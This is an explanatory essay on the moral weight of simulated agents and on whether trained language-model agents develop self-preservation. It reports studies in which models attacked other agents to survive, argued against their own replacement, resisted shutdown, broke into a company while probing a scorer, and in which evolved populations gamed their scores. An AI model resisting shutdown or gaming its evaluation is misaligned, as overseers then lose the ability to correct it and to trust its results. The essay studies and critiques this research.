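### How much a simulated life might matter

Tomasik argues that simple reinforcement-learning agents deserve a very small amount of moral consideration. He thinks that sentience comes in degrees, and that what animal brains do when they learn from reward and punishment matters to the animals' welfare. In his view, these agents do some of the same things in a simplified form. For example, bursts of dopamine in the brain closely match the learning signal in his formula.

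This applies most directly to Ackley and Littman's agents and to those of Kanagawa and Doya, which learn from an inherited sense of good and bad. Polyworld's agents do not learn from reward, but Tomasik thinks that sufficiently complex agents with goals probably matter even without it. He asks readers to imagine an elderly woman who can no longer learn from reward but can still talk about her experiences. He would still care a great deal about her. The example supports his view that feeling doesn't depend on continued learning, but it is weaker evidence that a simulated forager feels anything, because the woman has a human brain and could describe how she felt.

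Polyworld holds 300 agents for 500 generations, and an average life lasts 500 steps. Suppose someone ran a world of that size with agents that did learn from reward. If each generation completely replaced the last, the run would contain 150,000 lives (300 × 500) and 75 million steps of learning. Generations overlap, so the total would be lower. If a new generation began every 100 steps, the run would contain 15 million steps of learning, or about 30,000 lives.

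Tomasik guesses that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more per update than a reinforcement-learning program, though he says he made up the number. If we take a ratio of 1,000 and arbitrarily assume that the fly makes one update a second, the whole run would matter as much as 4 to 21 hours of one fly's life. Tomasik also cites an estimate of ten billion billion insects in the world, so on these figures a researcher who worried about the run should worry far more about insects.

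Tomasik says that even the many people who think a creature either feels something or does not should allow some chance that a simple agent feels, and multiply its importance by that chance. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000, and that if the agents do feel, each life matters as much as a fly's. The expected total for the run is then between 3 and 15 fly lives. But the agents share a design, so probably either all of them feel or none do. The run would almost certainly be harmless, with a slight chance of affecting 30,000 to 150,000 creatures that can suffer. There is little evidence for either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so these totals depend heavily on a guess.

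Even with a precise weight, we could not tell whether the run was good or bad for the agents. Tomasik points out that if an agent's life has a fixed length, adding the same amount to every reward leaves its best course of action unchanged. A programmer could therefore make every punishment a positive number without changing what the agent does. Similarly, adding 10 to every evaluation made by Ackley and Littman's agents would leave every learning signal the same, because each signal is the difference between two evaluations.

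Treating the learning signal itself as pleasure or pain doesn't help, because the signal is the change in an agent's evaluation, and these changes add up to the last evaluation minus the first. If the evaluation goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 0.1, the signals are +0.3 and −0.8, which total −0.5. By this measure, an agent that ate well for 400 steps and then starved would have had as good a life as one that starved from the start, if both began and ended with the same evaluations. This supports Tomasik's view that liking something is different from learning about it, but it leaves no clear way to identify a bad life in these simulations.

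One objection to Tomasik's argument is that it gives moral weight to too many things. If having goals is enough, route planners and database programs matter a little. He acknowledges that even a folding protein could count, because it settles into a shape that minimises its energy. He replies that such things could have "exceedingly minuscule" weight, so the practical consequences need not be drastic.

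That reply works only if the weights shrink faster than the numbers grow. A human body contains many trillions of proteins, so even if each one counted for a trillionth of a fly, they would together count for more than a fly. Tomasik needs a reason to give some goal-directed processes no weight, or weights so small that even huge numbers of them don't matter, and he doesn't offer one in his argument. The objection is weaker against foragers with inherited evaluators than against proteins, since the foragers have a signal that marks their own situation as better or worse.

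For researchers who want to be cautious anyway, Tomasik adapts three rules from animal research: replace these agents with less worrying programs, use fewer of them, and refine their training so that it relies more on reward than punishment. Using fewer agents makes some scientific controls harder to run. Yaeger and colleagues' lockstep control, for example, doubled the number of agents that lived and died. Refining the training is difficult in a simulated ecology, where selection sets the evaluators and works partly through starvation.

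## What the results suggest about agents shaped by training

Most AI systems in use are trained agents. A learning algorithm adjusts their parameters, without the births and deaths that shape evolved foragers. Some trained agents still act as if they wanted to keep running, and researchers disagree about whether evolution helps explain why.

### How training differs from selection by survival

Reinforcement learning uses reward from the start, but developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of mostly human writing. They then usually train it on example answers and, through reinforcement learning, on answers that people or automatic tests have rated.

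| | Selection by survival | Reinforcement learning | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes, through mutation and crossover | The actions that an agent tries | The model's predictions and, later, its answers |
| What the process keeps | Genomes whose carriers bred | Parameter changes that favour rewarded actions | Parameter changes that favour the training text or highly rated answers |
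| Who sets the score | Nobody, although a designer writes the world's rules | Usually an engineer | Developers, through their choice of texts, raters and tests |
| What the agent loses when an episode ends | Its existence and any further offspring | Any reward still to come, but not its parameters | Nothing in text prediction, and later the same as in reinforcement learning |
| Whether its own evaluator can change | Between generations, and in most designs not during life | The reward rule usually stays fixed, but learned predictions of reward change | Developers can replace the rating system, and training could change any evaluator inside the network |

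Hamidi and Deacon trace an animal's motivation to evolution over many generations, whereas in artificial intelligence an engineer supplies the reward. The engineer's choice affects whether a trained agent learns to seek or avoid its own end. In a hypothetical example, an agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches an exit 30 steps away, and the episode also ends if it falls into a pit 5 steps away. Reaching the exit gives a total of −30 and falling into the pit gives −5, so the agent learns to jump into the pit. If the reward were +1 for each step, the same algorithm would train it to avoid both the pit and the exit.

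Reinforcement learning can produce something like a survival drive or its opposite, depending on the reward. Selection by survival is less flexible, because a lineage whose members all killed themselves before breeding would disappear. A trained agent can also learn from fatal mistakes, since it can die in thousands of episodes and carry what it learned into the next one, whereas a simulated prey animal learns nothing from being eaten.

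### Whether evolution is a good guide to training

Training resembles selection in these simulations because both reward results regardless of what produced them. Selection kept agents that walked towards plants, whether an evaluator or a reflex moved them. A training algorithm rewards a correct answer whatever happened inside the network. Training might therefore leave an agent with internal standards that differ from the score, much as evolved evaluators came to rely on proxies. Staying switched on could become one of those standards, since an agent earns reward only while it is running.

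Critics of the comparison can reply that evolution uses much less information about an agent's behavior than reinforcement learning does. Abrantes and colleagues point out that evolutionary algorithms usually ignore the sequence of situations and actions in a life. If a Polyworld agent lives for 500 steps and has two children, selection can use only the two children, whereas reinforcement learning could use the reward from each of the 500 steps.

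Genes also control a brain only loosely. Polyworld's program chooses the strengths of individual connections at random, so no gene can store the fact that food lies in a particular corner. Evolution therefore has to give agents general rules for learning, or a liking for things that usually help. Training changes the parameters of the network that acts, so it has less need for an inherited sense of good and bad. On this view, humans' evolved taste for sugar is weak evidence of what training will put into a network.

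The simulations partly support the critics. Ackley and Littman's agents had evaluators because their designers built an evaluation network into each one, and Batali and Grundy found little improvement in evaluators when good instincts made them unnecessary. Neither result suggests that a separate evaluator will appear whenever training produces competent behaviour. But finer control over parameters doesn't guarantee that the score measures what the developer wanted, and two networks with the same score may still have learned different things.

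A related dispute is whether AI systems might start to evolve. Dan Hendrycks warned in 2023 that natural selection could favour AIs over humans, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry described evolvable AI as a threat in 2026. Maarten Boudry replied that AI is "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues note in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) that the argument has been mostly abstract. Their experiment answers part of it by showing that a population of language-model agents can evolve under very simple conditions.

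### The cases closest to evolution

Developers produce many versions of a model, release some and drop the rest. If the surviving versions influence the next ones, the process has some of the features of selection. A version that users were reluctant to give up might last longer and have more successors, even if nothing inside it registered whether it was running. For now, though, people choose which versions to keep, as breeders choose dogs. They can drop a version because it resists replacement, so this selection could reduce self-preservation as easily as increase it.

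Pilgrim and colleagues made the process more automatic. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer, while in the other they lost 1 unit for each token (piece of text) they produced and nothing for mistakes.

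The program removed agents that went bankrupt. It then chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, and a language model rewrote the parent's prompt to make a new agent. Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. In the market with fines, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even, and average accuracy rose to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used the starting average of 309 per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens, accuracy had fallen to 10%, and some prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

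Pilgrim and colleagues didn't tell the agents the payment rules, give them feedback, or let them remember earlier rounds, so the agents couldn't have been trying to avoid bankruptcy. Selection spread prompts that kept agents solvent without giving any agent a drive to stay solvent.

A third condition, in which the program removed two random agents each round, shows that selection caused the collapse. Accuracy in that condition went from 38% to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change, so the rewriting alone did not make agents less accurate. The experiment still differs from selection by survival, because the program ranked potential parents by profit. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

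Language models can also reproduce. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that a model that only copies its own parameter file doesn't evolve, because exact copies leave no variation for selection to act on. He therefore used very small language models that write out a string of code, their genome. The computer runs the code to train a new model on that same string, and the new model then writes out the string itself. Any errors it makes in copying act as mutations.

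Each model could use 40 units of computing. The founder needed 15.6 for its own training and 1 for each offspring, so it could produce 24. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations the average for working models was 92%, because models that copied themselves well left more offspring that could reproduce. The experiment shows that language models can evolve, but it has little bearing on whether they would evolve drives, since these models only write out their genomes. Hintze considers it currently infeasible, both technically and economically, for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

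An agent that has to pay for its own computing would be even more like a forager, with money in place of energy. The software project *Automaton* advertises an AI that can "earn its own existence" and replicate without human help, although this is a promotional claim. If such agents made altered copies of themselves and stopped running when their money ran out, selection by survival could begin without anyone intending it.

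In the closed world of *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents gather energy, reproduce, and have limited lifespans. They also write texts that remain after they die, which later agents can read and change. Developers usually keep a language model's parameters fixed in such worlds, so changes accumulate over generations mostly in the texts rather than in anything like an inherited evaluator.

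### Three explanations of self-preserving behaviour

An agent that avoids being switched off might do so because selection favoured agents that kept running. It might also do so because shutdown would prevent it from reaching some other goal, which is called instrumental self-preservation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives this kind of explanation, in which behaviour that looks like self-preservation can appear as a side effect when developers train a system to pursue goals competently, then give it tools and enough awareness of its situation. Or the agent might be imitating human text, which contains many stories about people trying to stay alive.

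| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| An end favoured by selection | The behaviour becomes more common over generations, but not in a control where survival is random |
| Instrumental self-preservation | The behaviour stops when shutdown no longer affects the agent's goal, and reverses when shutdown would help |
| Imitation of human text | The behaviour changes with the wording of a situation whose consequences stay the same, and weakens in models trained without survival stories |

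Suppose an operator is about to switch off an agent that has to deliver a report. In one version of the test, only the agent can deliver the report, and in another, a second program will deliver it equally well. If the agent resists only in the first version, the instrumental explanation fits. If it resists in both, but only when the instructions describe being switched off as death, imitation is more likely. An agent that resisted in every version might have a more general preference for staying on, but the experimenter would still need to study its history to find out whether selection had produced that preference.

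The explanations can also all be true at once. A model might learn from human text how to resist shutdown, resist because it has a task to finish, and come from a line of models that developers kept because those models finished their tasks.

*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes self-replicating programs that spend energy to compute and reproduce, and sometimes have to earn it by solving tasks together. They developed stable strategies that did not destroy one another. Imitation of human writing can't explain that restraint, because the programs had never received human text. Similar behaviour is much harder to explain in a language model that shares its food, because the model has read a great deal about sharing.

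### Language-model agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a world much like a simulated ecology. They based it on Sugarscape, a 1996 model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents compete for resources. The language model agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. Each source of food provides 50. An agent can also share energy with others, or kill another agent and take what it has.

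The agents' instructions describe these rules but set no goal. In one experiment with plentiful food, agents running GPT-4o-mini began reproducing without being told to, and the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Reproduction uses energy and doesn't help the parent live longer, so a desire to stay alive explains it poorly, and imitation fits better. An example of an agent's notes in the paper mentions maintaining "colony viability", although the published prompt does not mention a colony.

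To test behaviour under extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could roughly double that. They ran the test with the default instructions and again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and the instructions warned that stepping into the poison would soon kill the agent. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model attacked, shared or followed the instruction to fetch the treasure.

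| Model | Attacked, default | Attacked, "game" | Shared, default | Followed instruction, safe path | Followed instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
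| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami call the results the first empirical evidence for "genuine survival instincts" in language-model agents. They suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and that models learn this reasoning as they learn to predict text. They therefore explain the behaviour as imitation, although the word "instinct" suggests something closer to an evolved drive. They leave open whether the models have really formed goals or are matching patterns.

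The table gives reason to doubt that one general drive explains the behaviour. A model with a strong drive to survive should both attack when it is starving and stay out of the poison, but only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always followed the instruction to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly avoided the poison but gave away energy it needed to survive. The paper also reports that larger models were more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

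GPT-4o attacked less when an added sentence described the situation as a "game", but the reason is ambiguous. Masumori and Ikegami think the attacks dropped because they had reflected a real survival instinct and not strategic play. However, the energy rules were the same in both conditions, so the same drop would be expected if the model were continuing whichever kind of story the instructions suggested. Someone who favors the instinct explanation could reply that dying in a game matters less than really dying, so a model with a survival drive would also attack less. A better control would change the style of the instructions without changing how real the danger seems.

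Even the default instructions sound rather like a survival story. They include permission to "attack and kill" others, each agent's age, labelled "steps survived", and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". In preliminary tests, Masumori and Ikegami tried "attack" and "attack and eliminate" instead and saw similar behaviour, so the word "kill" probably didn't cause it on its own. They don't report removing the other cues.

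The poison test has a different problem. An agent that dies on the way can't bring back the treasure, so it has an instrumental reason to avoid the poison even if it cares only about the task. Models that always followed the instruction averaged 6.7 in northward progress when there was poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, probably because the poison killed them. A cleaner test would let the agent complete its task by dying. If it still refused, the need to survive to finish the task could not explain the refusal.

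The number of trials was probably very small. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixth, and the published averages and standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials per condition. With six trials, GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 17% would be a drop from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the table shows attacks falling from 50% to none in the "game" condition, but the text describes the reverse. There seems to be no direct replication yet, and all eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are not a good guide to current models.

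### When the goal changes and survival doesn't

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a similar world in which agents spend energy by thinking. Each of five language models pays for every token it generates:

energy cost = 0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A model with 4 billion parameters uses 300 units of energy for 10,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion uses 450. An agent gains 200, 500 or 800 units for answering an exam question correctly, depending on the question's difficulty. An agent that runs out of energy stops, but another agent can restart it by donating some.

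The instructions name survival as the agents' main motivation, so the experiment can't show that self-preservation appears without prompting. It is more useful for testing whether the agents' goal affects how they treat their own survival. When Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximise their own energy, none made donations, and the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, 29% of one smaller model's actions were donations, mostly to restart the larger models. That model ran out of energy at least once in two of the five runs.

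This roughly fits the instrumental explanation, since the agents protected their energy when that served the goal and risked it when the goal changed. But the new goal also made the instructions sound more cooperative, and a model imitating a good team member might behave the same way. The donations didn't help much, because every model in the cooperative runs used more energy than it earned. When Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting extra energy from larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated.

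The same difficulty arises in *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which tested whether language models make riskier choices when their instructions stress the importance of the task, the model's own value, or its long-term interests. Each kind of emphasis increased risky choices in every model tested. The effect of stressing the task suggests instrumental self-preservation, but when the instructions stressed the model's own value, the model could have been imitating, acting from a real concern for itself, or doing what the instructions implied.

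Changing the training text gives more direct evidence about whether models learn self-preservation by imitation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers in which an AI explains why its continued operation matters. The models then argued for their own preservation in conversations of up to eight turns about replacement and similar threats. Examples in text are therefore enough to produce self-preserving arguments without any selection by survival, though this doesn't establish that ordinary models learned such behaviour in the same way.

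*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model judges whether a new system should replace an old one, once as the old system and once as its possible replacement. If the model exaggerates the costs of switching only when it is the old system, its judgement favours whichever system it takes itself to be. Swapping the roles controls for a general preference for old or new software, but the model could still be imitating an employee whose job is threatened.

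Some language models resist or interfere with shutdown in tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the evidence it reviews does not yet show whether this behaviour is instrumental self-preservation or a simpler response to how the scenarios were designed. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise notes that a model's choice to keep running in its test does not demonstrate a motive to survive. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their scorer worked.

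### Lessons from badly scored organisms

Digital evolution has often shown how a score can reward the wrong thing. In an earlier version of his experiment, Hintze chose parents by how little computing they had used in training and didn't count how many working offspring they produced. If one model needs 15.6 units of computing and a mutant needs only 0.1, this rule makes the mutant 156 times as likely to become a parent. In generation 17, a mutant that had destroyed some of its own genes, and so barely trained, filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

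Training that uses few resources helps a population that can reproduce, but Hintze's score gave credit for it even when reproduction failed. Similarly, short answers did well in the market that charged only for tokens, whether or not they were right. Polyworld's early populations lived on energy that a programming mistake created at each birth. None of these populations needed to represent the rule it exploited, unlike an agent that looks for loopholes.

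A score can also measure the right thing in too few situations. Chaumont and Adami (2011), in *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics*, evolved simulated legged animals that had to reach food. A fifth of each population survived each round, and a high score on the researchers' measure improved an animal's chance of surviving. At first, the highest scorers were animals that happened to move towards the food. An animal that always walks straight ahead scores well if the food is always in front of it. In an early set of 400 runs, only about 3% produced an animal that took different paths to different food positions.

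Chaumont and Adami improved the test in stages. They placed food in several directions, gradually added random changes to its position, and made animals reach several pieces in a row without resetting their internal state. The last change mattered because an animal's speed in reaching the first piece did not predict how well it would find the next ones. The best animals eventually reached multiple pieces of food more than 90% of the time on average.

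Traits left out of the score can also decay. Hintze gave one line of self-copying models 100 facts to carry but selected only for copying accurately and with few resources. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. In another line, he selected for skill at catching falling blocks. The model reached a perfect score after 107 steps, but a mutation in the unscored part of its code had doubled the resources needed to make a copy.
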